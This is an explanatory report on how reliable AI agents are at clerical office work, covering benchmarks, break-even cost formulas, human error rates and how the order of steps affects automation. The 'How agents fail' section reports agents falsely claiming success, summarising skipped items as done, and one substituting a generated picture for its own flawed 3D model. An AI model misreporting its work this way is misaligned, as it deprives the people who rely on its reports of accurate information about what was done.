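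The first version of *SpreadsheetBench*, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues built from shorter questions on Excel forums, has a top score of 70%. Among newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) in October, at $15.93 and about half an hour per test. But on MBABench 2.0, another test of building financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, for GPT-6 Astra. The gap probably reflects differences in the tasks and grading more than differences between the models.

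Microsoft Research's *Mind the Gap* (2026) tests AI on 200 practical tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint from China's national computer exam. In June, the best model that had to write its code in one attempt, without running it, earned 36.6% of the points. When they could run and repair their code, Claude Code earned 53.0% and Codex 68.8%, while answers that exam candidates had posted online earned 95.5%. A certificate requires 60 points on the full exam, which also includes multiple-choice questions, so Codex's score is not equivalent to a pass. Codex's code almost always ran without errors, but it often made the wrong changes to the document. Some of those faults, such as a wrong typeface, are minor in practice.

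Longer assignments go beyond clerical work, but they show how agents perform when information is scattered. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each several weeks long, with thousands of files in total. Claude Fable 5 led at the June launch but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In early December Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. These ratings are based partly on comparisons between two models' work. They rank the models but don't measure how many tasks the leader finished. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 took about 23 minutes per task.

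Agents struggle partly because they have trouble understanding the files. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems expert-level questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without requiring any edits. The strongest system scored about 59% in its default setting, and more reasoning made little difference.

### How agents fail

The most troublesome failures are those in which the agent reports success although the result is wrong. In April, Shepard and Salimans found such false reports in 72% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

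Out of 100 tasks, Opus 4.7 finished about 10 correctly and failed 90, but it reported success on about 65 of the failures. If it also reported success on all 10 correct tasks, then 10 of its 75 success reports were true, or about one in eight.

Three other failures lie behind many of the wrong results:

- Agents skip items in a list. Given 12 emails or 8 sales leads to process, a model often handles some of them and then writes its summary as if it had done them all. A clerk who finds the first few entries correct may not look at the rest.
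- Agents look in the wrong place. They expect a customer's details in the customer database, when the office keeps them in a spreadsheet, and they give up after a general search or two.
- Agents read instructions loosely. They paraphrase a text that had to appear word for word, or leave out a value that a message had to contain. AutomationBench checks for exact matches, so a colleague might have accepted some of these messages.

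Zapier's leaderboard page still gives the April percentages, but newer models have since replaced those at the top. The evidence on later models is indirect but mostly suggests that the habits persisted into the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 took the fewest rounds per task and did worse than models that kept working, which fits with stopping too early. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents dropped requirements, guessed when they could have asked the simulated user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by adding a second agent as a critic. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own malformed 3D model.

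No comparable count exists for the models that led in December, but the April figures can show what would happen if agents finished more tasks and still reported false successes at the same rate. Suppose an agent finishes 58 tasks out of 100 and reports success on 72% of its failures. It would send 58 true success reports and about 30 false ones. About two in three reports would be true, up from one in eight, but that is still not reliable enough to file the results unread.

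### Does an agent get the same job right every time?

A completion rate of 70% could mean that an agent does seven kinds of job correctly every time and always fails at three others, or that it does every kind of job correctly seven times out of ten. A firm could use the first agent by giving it only the seven kinds of job it does correctly, but with the second it would need to check the work on every kind of job.

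Researchers separate the two by repeating each task. The usual measure, pass^k, comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* independent attempts. If an agent had the same chance *p* of completing each task, pass^k would equal *p*ᵏ. At 66% and five attempts, that is 0.66⁵, or about 13%.

Real agents do much better than this. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test with 80 questions that require calculations from spreadsheets and documents, with five attempts at each. In August, GPT-5.5 answered correctly on 66% of attempts and got 50% of the questions right all five times, so its failures were mostly concentrated on particular questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent: it was right on 64% of attempts, but it got 81% of the questions right at least once and only 41% every time.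 On the 40% that it got right only some of the time, it succeeded in slightly more than half of its attempts.

Those 40% are awkward for an office because a successful trial is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again. An agent may reconcile the accounts correctly in a demonstration and get them wrong the following month purely by chance.

Consistency has improved since. In early December, the most consistent model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, up from 54% for the best model in August. It missed the other 37.5% at least once. The highest rate for single attempts was 71.3%, by Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines. Astra's single-attempt rate was no higher than that, so at least seven out of eight of its correct answers came from questions it got right every time.

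Artificial Analysis examined 1,567 failed attempts at the same test by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model chose a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck with it. Repeating a job will not help much if the agent makes the same wrong assumption each time; a different model may help more. In April, Opus 4.7 failed 70% of the AutomationBench tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved, and Gemini failed 71% of those that Opus solved.

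Each AnalystAgent question requires an agent to work out an answer, but much clerical work also involves changing records. Shepard and Salimans report that an agent's total AutomationBench score usually varies by less than one percentage point between runs. An agent could still score 58% twice and finish partly different tasks each time.

### Simulated offices and real ones

AutomationBench is easier than a real office in some ways. Agents never have to log in, and no colleague replies late or changes their mind halfway through. The simulated company also resets before each task, so the benchmark cannot measure how mistakes accumulate. In a real office, an agent might enter a wrong exchange rate on Monday that another workflow uses on Friday.

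The tasks are also artificial. Shepard and Salimans had AI models write them, following patterns from real customers' workflows, and inspected only samples. They acknowledge that some tasks may be unrealistic or impossible. Their grading works best on records and messages with fixed contents, so it is little help in judging whether an apology to an angry customer strikes the right tone.

In other ways the test is harder than ordinary work, because its designers added traps. When they gave models a hint sheet with the right addresses and an explanation of what the requests needed, even small models scored around 80% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 97% of a separate set of simple workflows but scored 1.5% on the main test.

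Those two figures differ by more than any two models in the April ranking, so the amount of guesswork in an office's instructions may matter more than its choice of model. Instructions that name the record, the rule and the recipient are close to the simple set, while a vague request like "deal with the Meridian thing" is close to the main test.

Shepard and Salimans also give no score for people. A new clerk without access to colleagues would surely fall for some of the same traps, and people scored 27.79 on Baidu's test, so the human score may not be near 100%. A firm that wants its own figure could take fifty finished jobs from last year, have an agent redo them in a copy of its systems, and compare the records.

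## How reliable must an agent be before delegation pays?

An agent that completes 60% of its jobs can save money on one kind of work and lose it on another. Whether delegation saves money depends mainly on what an uncaught mistake costs and how cheaply someone can check the result. The break-even reliability is the completion rate above which delegating a workflow costs less on average than having a person do it. A short calculation gives this rate for any job.

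### The break-even rule

The calculation needs seven quantities:

- H is the cost of a person doing the job, which is mostly wages.
- e is the share of jobs that the person gets wrong.
- A is the agent's cost per job.
- V is the cost of a check, meaning a person's review of the result before anyone relies on it.
- p is the agent's completion rate.
- d is the share of wrong results that the check catches.
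- L is the loss from an undetected error, a mistake that gets past the check or that nobody looked for.

If a person does the job, the firm pays H every time and loses L in a share e of cases, so the average cost is H + eL. If an agent does it, the firm pays A + V every time. In a share 1 − p of cases the result is wrong. The check catches a share d of those, and a person redoes the job at cost H. The remaining wrong results get through and cost L each. Delegation pays when

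A + V + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L) < H + eL

and solving for p gives

p > 1 − (H + eL − A − V) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

The highest failure rate a firm can accept without losing money is what it would save per job if the agent never failed, divided by the average cost of a failure. If the saving is $9 and a failure costs $20, that rate is 45%. When checking the work costs nearly as much as doing the job, the saving can be zero or negative, and then even a perfect agent isn't worth using.

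### An example in dollars

These inputs are illustrative. The job costs $12 when a person does it, about half an hour at a secretary's median wage. The agent costs $1 per job, a little more than the cheapest leading models cost per task on Zapier's test in December. Checking a result takes about eight minutes, which costs $3, and catches 80% of wrong results. The person gets 2% of jobs wrong.

| Loss from an undetected error | Break-even with a check | Break-even without a check |
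|---|---|---|
| $50 | 54% | 76% |
| $500 | 84% | 96% |
| $2,000 | 88% | 97.5% |
| Very large | 90% | 98% |

In the first row, a flawless agent would save 12 + 0.02 × 50 − 1 − 3 = $9 per job. Each failure costs 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 50 = $19.60 on average. Delegation therefore breaks even when the agent fails 9 / 19.60, or about 46%, of its jobs, so it must complete at least 54%. If the loss is $2,000 instead of $50, a flawless agent saves $48 per job and each failure costs $409.60, so the agent must complete about 88%.

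If the agent's work isn't checked, V and d are zero and the rule becomes p > 1 − e − (H − A)/L. The saving in wages must then cover the full loss from every failure.

When L is very large, wages stop mattering and only the number of undetected errors counts. An unchecked agent must then match the person's 98% accuracy. If a check catches four out of five wrong results, the agent can be wrong five times as often as the person, so it needs only 90% accuracy. The 90% figure assumes that people make no mistakes when they redo rejected jobs. If they get 2% of those wrong, the agent needs just under 91%.

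### When is the check worth its cost?

The table compares the agent with a person, but the firm must also decide whether to check the agent's work. Each wrong result that the check catches costs the firm H instead of L, so checking saves money when the agent's failure rate is above V / (d(L − H)). In the example, this threshold is about 10% when an undetected error costs $50, and 0.19% when it costs $2,000.

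So at $50, a person should do the job if the agent completes less than 54% of such jobs, and a checked agent should do it between 54% and 90%. Above 90%, the check costs more than it saves. At $2,000, the firm should keep checking until the agent completes 99.8%. The break-even rates without a check, 76% and 97.5%, matter only to a firm that can't or won't check.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a model in which the checker decides how long to look. If finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and an undetected one wastes ten hours, checking is worthwhile until the error rate drops to about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a sensible checker spends less time checking as the agent improves, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. This means d is not fixed, because it falls as people come to trust the agent. *Delegation and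 Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model to show that slight differences in a worker's ability to spot errors can change whether she does best to do the job herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

A firm rarely knows p in advance. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that someone must check about 3/q results and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that an error rate is below q. In the $50 example, 29 clean jobs in a row are enough to justify dropping the check. In the $2,000 example it takes almost 1,600, which is more than many small offices do in a year. Overestimating the agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. With Lijo's figures, someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is ends up losing about 34 minutes per job, while someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable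 loses about 7.

### How often do people get it wrong?

The agent competes with people, who also make mistakes, and e varies widely with the work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pools the results of 84 papers on how research data get into databases:

| Method | Share of fields wrong |
|---|---|
| Two people type the same data | 0.14% |
| One person types the data | 0.29% |
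| Optical scanning | 0.74% |
| Someone extracts the data from medical records | 6.57% |

Only the last method requires a person to read a file and decide what belongs in each field, and its error rate is more than twenty times that of plain typing.

These are rates per field, whereas e is a rate per job. With seven typed fields at 0.29% each, about 2% of jobs contain an error, as in the example. With seven fields extracted from records at 6.57% each, 38% of jobs would contain one. An agent therefore has much more room for mistakes when it replaces somebody who interprets documents than when it replaces somebody who copies them, although interpretation is also harder for the agent.

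People's errors also bunch together. In a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, staff entered every record twice, and *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* reports the errors found by comparing the two entries. In the records of individuals, 0.7% of fields were wrong on average, and 24% of records had at least one error. Each record had about 162 fields, so if the errors had been scattered at random, about two thirds of records would have had at least one. Some districts had no faulty records, while in one district 64% were faulty. A firm that uses a published average for e may therefore be far off its own clerks' error rate.

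Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, estimates that people make mistakes in 1% to 5% of simple but non-trivial actions, such as writing a formula. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets got 3.9% of cells wrong. Because formulas use values from other cells, these small error rates produce many wrong totals. Auditors who spent days on each of 85 real spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

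The 94% counts any error, and many of those would have done no harm. For the break-even rule, e should count only errors that cost about L. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two senior spreadsheet auditors independently gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". Field audits collected in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that were unlikely to catch the majority of errors. If e is 5% instead of 2%, the break-even rate for the $2,000 job with a check falls from 88% to 74%. If e is 0.3%, about the error rate for typing a single field, the break-even rate rises to almost 97%.

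Panko also collected evidence on d, and it suggests that 80% is optimistic. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. In one study of experienced developers, nobody found all 14 errors, and each of the seven hardest was found by fewer than 40% of participants. Experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no more accurate. At d = 0.6, the example's break-even rates with a check rise from 54% to 67% at a loss of $50, and from 88% to 94% at $2,000. These experiments used people's mistakes, and an agent's may be easier or harder to spot. Some may be harder, because inspectors are especially likely to overlook omissions and agents often skip items in a list.

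### How step errors add up

The completion rate of a workflow also depends on its length. If each of n steps succeeds independently with the same probability s, and every step must be right, the whole workflow succeeds with probability sⁿ. A twelve-step workflow therefore succeeds 89% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 54% of the time if each step is 95% reliable.

These happen to be almost exactly the two break-even rates with a check. For the 12-step job, an agent that gets 99% of steps right is only just good enough if an undetected error costs $2,000, and one that gets 95% right roughly breaks even if the error costs $50. Without a check, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of steps right to break even when an error costs $2,000. Longer jobs require even higher reliability per step. At 99% per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps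 (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

Real agents can do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives agents long series of dependent tasks on program interfaces. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for series of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those series. Part of the gap comes from the grading. For a series, the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so an agent can make a mistake in the middle and still pass. The rest appears to be real competence. An office would benefit less from the part that comes from grading, because a notice that the agent forgot to send at step 4 is still a failure even if no later step depended on it.

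*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Reliability fell faster than it would if steps failed independently, which the paper attributes to errors being correlated across steps. Correlation alone is a weak explanation, because when errors cluster in the same runs, more runs have none. Clustering lowers the completion rate only if the agent would have repaired a single error but can't recover from several.

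A more convincing explanation is that steps get harder inside a longer job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models a synthetic task in which a program could check every step, and the same task with twice as many steps. In all four experiments the models did worse on the first steps of the longer version, even though those steps were the same in both. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer lists in the instruction. If this carries over to offices, giving an agent 20 invoices at a time would be safer than giving it 200.

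Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a job. The philosopher Toby Ord first suggested that the risk stays constant, which would give each agent something like a half-life. He withdrew the idea in 2026 and says in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk seems to fall. But Zhao shows that the usual data, success rates for tasks of different lengths, cannot prove this. Hard tasks tend to fail early, so the tasks still on course after an hour are mostly easy ones. The average risk can therefore fall even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

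*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and adds that long runs tend to either end well or go badly off course. A firm can multiply the success rates of the individual steps for a first estimate of whether a 12-step workflow is worth trying, but it should then measure how often the whole workflow is completed.

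### What retries and automatic tests change

An automatic test is a program that checks a result against a rule. It might confirm that an invoice's lines add up to its total, that the supplier exists, or that 12 emails produced 12 entries. It costs almost nothing to run, and it can send a failed job back to the agent before a person sees it.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of jobs, and a test catches 80% of the wrong results, which the agent then retries once. It retries 24 jobs in every 100. If each retry also has a 70% chance of success, about 17 succeed, and the completion rate rises to 87% for an extra 24 cents per job. If the agent fails the same jobs every time, the rate stays at 70%.

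Real agents fall between these extremes, but retries help less than the simple calculation suggests. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs on tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's runs at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

Retries can also increase the number of wrong results that get through. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier rates the AI's answers and releases only those it rates highly enough, while human experts handle the rest. On difficult questions with a threshold of 0.90, the verifier released 31.7% of answers after one round, and 13.5% of those were wrong. A second round raised the share released to 62.9%, and 14.4% of those were wrong. The number of wrong answers released per 100 questions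 therefore rose from about four to about nine. When the researchers required an error rate of 5% or less, the system could not approve any arrangement, even with 800 expert evaluations to learn from.

Tests are most valuable in the middle of a workflow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In the paper's model, success over long runs depends mainly on how often an agent detects and repairs an error. If a test catches the wrong exchange rate at step 2, the agent has to redo one step instead of twelve. However, tests remove the obvious mistakes first, so the person who checks the final result sees fewer but subtler errors. This means d is likely to fall as p rises, and a firm should measure both again after adding tests.

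### Published versions of the calculation

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, give a threshold for choosing an agent over a chat assistant. The agent's success rate must exceed the assistant's by at least the agent's extra cost in time and interruptions divided by L, the cost of a failure. If a person takes the place of the chat assistant, this is the break-even rule without a check, which in the example is 98% minus $11/L. The threshold has no separate term for a check that misses some errors.

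Alpay and Alpay conclude that a few very expensive failures favour the agent, but this is true only if the agent is slower but more reliable than the alternative. In clerical work the agent is usually cheaper and less reliable, so expensive failures count against it. A cautious office should therefore use a high estimate of L, whereas Alpay and Alpay advise using a low one in uncertain cases.

The best-known cost analysis is in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, and other experts compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, a professional took 404 minutes on average, worth $361. Reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar and beat the professional's work 39% of the time.

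In the simplest scenario, someone tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole job from scratch if it isn't good enough. This assumes that reviews are always right and people never err, so the break-even rule reduces to p > (A + V)/H. With OpenAI's figures, the model must win about 24% of the time to save money and 28% to save time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work about 11% more expensive, while GPT-5 cut the cost by about 15%. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5 cut the cost by 39% and GPT-4o nearly doubled it.

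These savings fall far short of the claim, made when the test was released, that models work roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the claim but added that it counts only the model's running time and price. Lijo recalculated the time saved under different assumptions about repairs. GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times as fast if every unsatisfactory result needs a complete redo, and 3.56 times as fast if each needs only a trivial fix. No model can do much better than 3.56 times while someone spends 109 minutes reviewing each result.

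The 15% saving may be too low because a result judged worse than an experienced professional's can still be usable. Experts most often rated such results from GPT-5 "acceptable but subpar". The saving may also be too high because Patwardhan and colleagues multiply the average failure rate by the average cost of a task, although models lost more often on longer tasks, which cost more to redo.

The analysis also leaves out undetected errors. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or up to 1.8% of all tasks, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed 40% of these, as Panko's inspectors did with spreadsheet errors, an average loss of about $7,400 per missed failure would cancel the saving of $54 per task. A loss of that size is quite plausible in some of the 44 occupations tested.

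GPT-5 is now several generations old. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 only a few months later. If review costs the same and the model still costs about a dollar, that rate would cut the cost of the work by nearly half. The rate may include ties, but models are clearly improving. As they do, review becomes the main expense, and a firm gains more from making results quicker to check than from using a slightly better model.

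### Are the last few points of accuracy worth buying?

A firm can make an agent more reliable by paying for clearer rules, more tests, cleaner records or a more expensive model. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and people do the rest.

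A firm should stop improving an agent when the next improvement would cost more than it saves. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 of the $2,000 jobs and checks the results, so each failure costs $409.60. Suppose also that each halving of the agent's failure rate costs $8,000. Going from 10% to 5% avoids 50 failures and saves about $20,500. Going from 5% to 2.5% saves about $10,200. The next halving would save about $5,100, less than the $8,000 it costs. The firm should stop at 2.5% and keep people to check the results and redo the failures.

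Li and colleagues estimated their cost curve from experiments with computer vision (AI that interprets images). They applied it to 420 tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 experts how accurately each task must be done. For a firm that builds its own system, it was worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, and most of that work only partly. When many firms split the cost of building one system, that percentage rises sharply, and the firms that adopt it automate most of the task.

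The claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome is harder to accept for office agents, because general accuracy has been getting cheaper. An office that buys an agent doesn't pay to train the model, and scores on Zapier's test rose steeply during 2026 without a matching rise in the price of an attempt. But the argument still fits in part. The most expensive accuracy gains for an office probably come from handling its own peculiarities, such as a customer with two accounts or an unwritten rule. A new model won't fix those, and each may affect only a few jobs a year.

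Set-up costs also make delegation more worthwhile at large volumes. With an agent that completes 80% of the $50 jobs, the firm saves about $5 per job after checking costs. If setting up the agent takes $2,000 of staff time, the firm recovers that cost after about 400 jobs.

### Where clerical tasks fall on the scale

The table below applies the rule to six common tasks. All the inputs are rough guesses about an ordinary office. The agent costs $1 per job, except for the monthly report, where it costs $5.

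| Task | Person's cost (H) | Check (V) | Share caught (d) | Person's error rate (e) | Loss (L) | Break-even with a check | Break-even without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up meeting notes | $12 | $2 | 80% | 2% | $15 | 26% | 25% |
| Drafting a routine reply | $4 | $1 | 90% | 2% | $30 | 61% | 88% |
| Moving a meeting | $3 | $0.50 | 90% | 2% | $40 | 66% | 93% |
| Assembling a monthly report | $90 | $30 | 60% | 5% | $500 | 69% | 78% |
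| Entering an invoice | $4 | $1.50 | 80% | 2% | $100 | 85% | 95% |
| Paying a supplier | $6 | $2 | 80% | 0.5% | $5,000 | 97.2% | 99.4% |

Meeting notes are the easiest case. A missing item does little harm, the people who attended can correct it, and a separate check isn't worth $2. Supplier payments are the hardest, because an agent must get about 97 in 100 right even when its work is checked. The monthly report requires fairly low reliability because it takes a person half a day, but that doesn't make it a good first choice, since agents are much worse at long documents than at short messages.

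Zapier's results, 43% to 68% on its difficult tasks and 97% on its simple ones, give a rough idea of which jobs meet these thresholds. Meeting notes are worth delegating at either level. Replies and calendar changes are borderline if the instructions are vague, and invoices are worth delegating only if the rules are explicit. Supplier payments fall just short of their threshold even at 97%.

For payments, the cheapest improvement may be to reduce the loss from a mistake (L) rather than raise the agent's reliability (p). If the firm lets the agent pay only approved suppliers, using bank details already on file and up to a fixed limit, most mistakes become overpayments that a supplier can return. Cutting the loss from $5,000 to $200 lowers the break-even rate with a check from 97% to 91%.

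## How does the order of steps change what is worth automating?

The break-even rule treats a workflow as one unit that either a person or an agent completes, but an office can also give some steps to an agent and the rest to a clerk. Demirer and colleagues show that giving each step to whichever of them does it faster can make the workflow take more than twice as long as the best arrangement, because a single check can cover several AI steps if no manual step interrupts them.

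### One check for several steps

In their model, a job is a fixed series of steps, and every step has to be right. A firm can handle each step in one of three ways:

- A person does it by hand.
- AI does it and a person checks the result. If the result is wrong, AI tries again until it succeeds.
- AI does it and passes the result straight to another AI step, so nobody checks it.

The last option exists only inside an AI chain, where a person checks nothing but the final output.

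If AI gets a step right with probability *q*, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average, and a person checks each one. Checking time includes writing the instruction. A step with a four-minute check and a 50% success rate takes a person eight minutes on average. A chain succeeds only if every step does, and a person checks only the last step, so the average human time is the time for that check divided by the product of the steps' success rates. Demirer and colleagues treat the AI itself as free, which is nearly true for an office that pays a flat subscription.

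The numbers in the table come from one of their examples. The invoice tasks and the use of minutes are an illustration.

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes per check | AI success rate | Minutes if AI does it and a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the order, delivery note and emails behind an invoice | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choose the budget to charge | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Enter the invoice | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

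If each step is considered separately, a person should gather the paperwork and choose the budget, and AI should enter the invoice. That takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the finished entry, the job takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes.

AI ends up choosing the budget, although a person takes about half as long, because if a person did it, the quick check at the end could no longer cover the paperwork. Choosing the budget and entering the invoice take 14.8 minutes as a chain and 10.4 if a person chooses the budget. But once AI chooses the budget, extending the chain back to the paperwork adds only 0.8 minutes and saves 25 minutes.

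Demirer and colleagues prove that a step can be worth automating however large a person's advantage at it, provided the neighbouring steps are suitable. They also prove that if AI becomes more reliable at an automated step or its neighbours, the step never goes back to a person, as long as the rest of the workflow stays the same.

The saving depends heavily on the check taking only four minutes. Checking the paperwork alone takes 25 minutes, presumably because the checker has to repeat the search, but in the chain a quick look at the finished entry is supposed to reveal a missing delivery note. Demirer and colleagues reply that the principle still holds if a longer chain takes longer to check, as long as the extra checking time is less than the time needed to do the added step. In this example, the clerk checks almost four attempts per invoice on average, so the chain saves time only if each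 check takes less than about nine minutes.

The model also assumes that the check catches every error. If it caught 80% of wrong results, as in the earlier break-even example, about 37% of the invoices the clerk accepted would be wrong, because three out of four attempts fail and each failure is another chance for a mistake to get through. An average loss of about 74 minutes per undetected error, or $29 at a secretary's median wage, would then cancel the saving, and a wrong invoice can easily cost more than that.

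Retrying is also unreliable, because an agent that fails a job once often fails it again, as the repeated runs on METR's tasks showed. If the clerk instead checks one attempt and does the whole job by hand when it is wrong, the average time is 33 minutes, and the saving shrinks from about 20 minutes to about two.

### Why it matters which steps are next to each other

Another of their examples has four steps. Two take 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and AI gets them right 70% of the time. The other two take 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 minutes to check, and AI gets them right 30% of the time.

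Suppose the steps that suit AI are copying an invoice into the accounts and drafting the payment request, and the hard steps are phoning the warehouse about a delivery and settling a disputed charge with the supplier. In one office, the two kinds alternate. The clerk copies the invoice, phones the warehouse, drafts the request and then settles the charge. No step is worth giving to AI in this order. Copying takes 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, compared with 8 by hand. An AI chain covering the copying, the phone call and the draft would take about 41 minutes, compared with 22 by hand. The clerk therefore does all four steps by hand, in 28 minutes.

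In another office, the clerk copies the invoice and drafts the request before dealing with the warehouse and the supplier. AI can then do the copying and drafting with one check, in 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. The whole job takes about 24.2 minutes, 13% less. Both offices do the same four steps, so an exposure index would give them the same score.

Demirer and colleagues take the order of the steps as fixed, but some offices could change theirs. A clerk might make all the day's phone calls in the morning and leave the agent to do the paperwork without interruption. Other steps can't move. For example, a firm wants to know that the goods arrived before it pays for them.

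To compare longer workflows, they define a fragmentation index, which is high when the steps AI does well are far apart. In the index's simplest form, the order of the steps matters only through the sum of the products of neighbouring success rates. A higher sum means less fragmentation. For the four steps above, the sum is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.63 in the alternating order and 0.79 when similar steps are together. They prove that, under these simple conditions, the index lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest possible cost, so it is only a rough guide to cost.

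### Why better AI may change little and then a lot

Suppose the workflow has only two steps, choosing the budget and entering the invoice, which take the same times as before, and AI improves steadily. Demirer and colleagues measure AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that AI enters the invoice correctly equals its quality. Choosing the budget is as hard as eleven such steps in a row, so the probability that AI chooses correctly is its quality raised to the eleventh power.

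| AI quality | Chooses the budget correctly | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Almost never | A person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI enters the invoice, a person does the rest | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI enters the invoice, a person does the rest | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

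Below a quality of 0.50, improvements save no time because the office doesn't use AI. Between 0.80 and 0.90, they save about half a minute. At about 0.92, the chain becomes the fastest arrangement and the clerk stops choosing budgets. Each further improvement then saves nearly 30 times as much as it did just before, because it makes both steps more likely to succeed. The total time doesn't drop suddenly at 0.92, since both arrangements take equally long there.

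In a longer workflow, several steps can move to AI at once in this way. An office that sees almost no benefit from one new model will therefore struggle to predict what the next one will do. Demirer and colleagues compare this with steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. They don't test the threshold effect with data, though, and real firms may take years to reorganise after doing so becomes worthwhile.

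### What the evidence shows

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know three things about each step: whether AI could do it, whether people use AI for it, and where it comes in the workflow. For the first two, they applied Eloundou's human ratings of exposure and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to the O*NET tasks of 872 occupations. By these measures, AI could help with 44% of the tasks, and people used Claude for 13%.

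O*NET doesn't give the order in which workers do their tasks, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks into the most reasonable order. They also used a catalogue of 525 processes, with 13,482 steps, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, which documents business processes such as procurement and order management. Its members record the steps in the order people perform them, so the researchers didn't need a language model to order them.

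The AI steps do cluster. In the occupations, the average unbroken run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long, longer than in typical random reshufflings of the same tasks. In the business processes it was 1.16, against 1.09 by chance. These differences are very unlikely to be accidental, but the runs are short, and most AI steps stand alone. The pattern is also weaker among the tasks that workers perform often. The researchers tested twelve definitions of "often", and the runs were clearly longer than chance under four of them.

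A step is also more likely to involve AI when the step next to it does. The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, such as analysing data as a receptionist and as an astronomer. People were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task when an adjacent step also involved AI. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared only occupations of the same family or tasks of the same type, which is still sizeable when the average is 13%. After these adjustments, AI use in steps two places away made no detectable difference.

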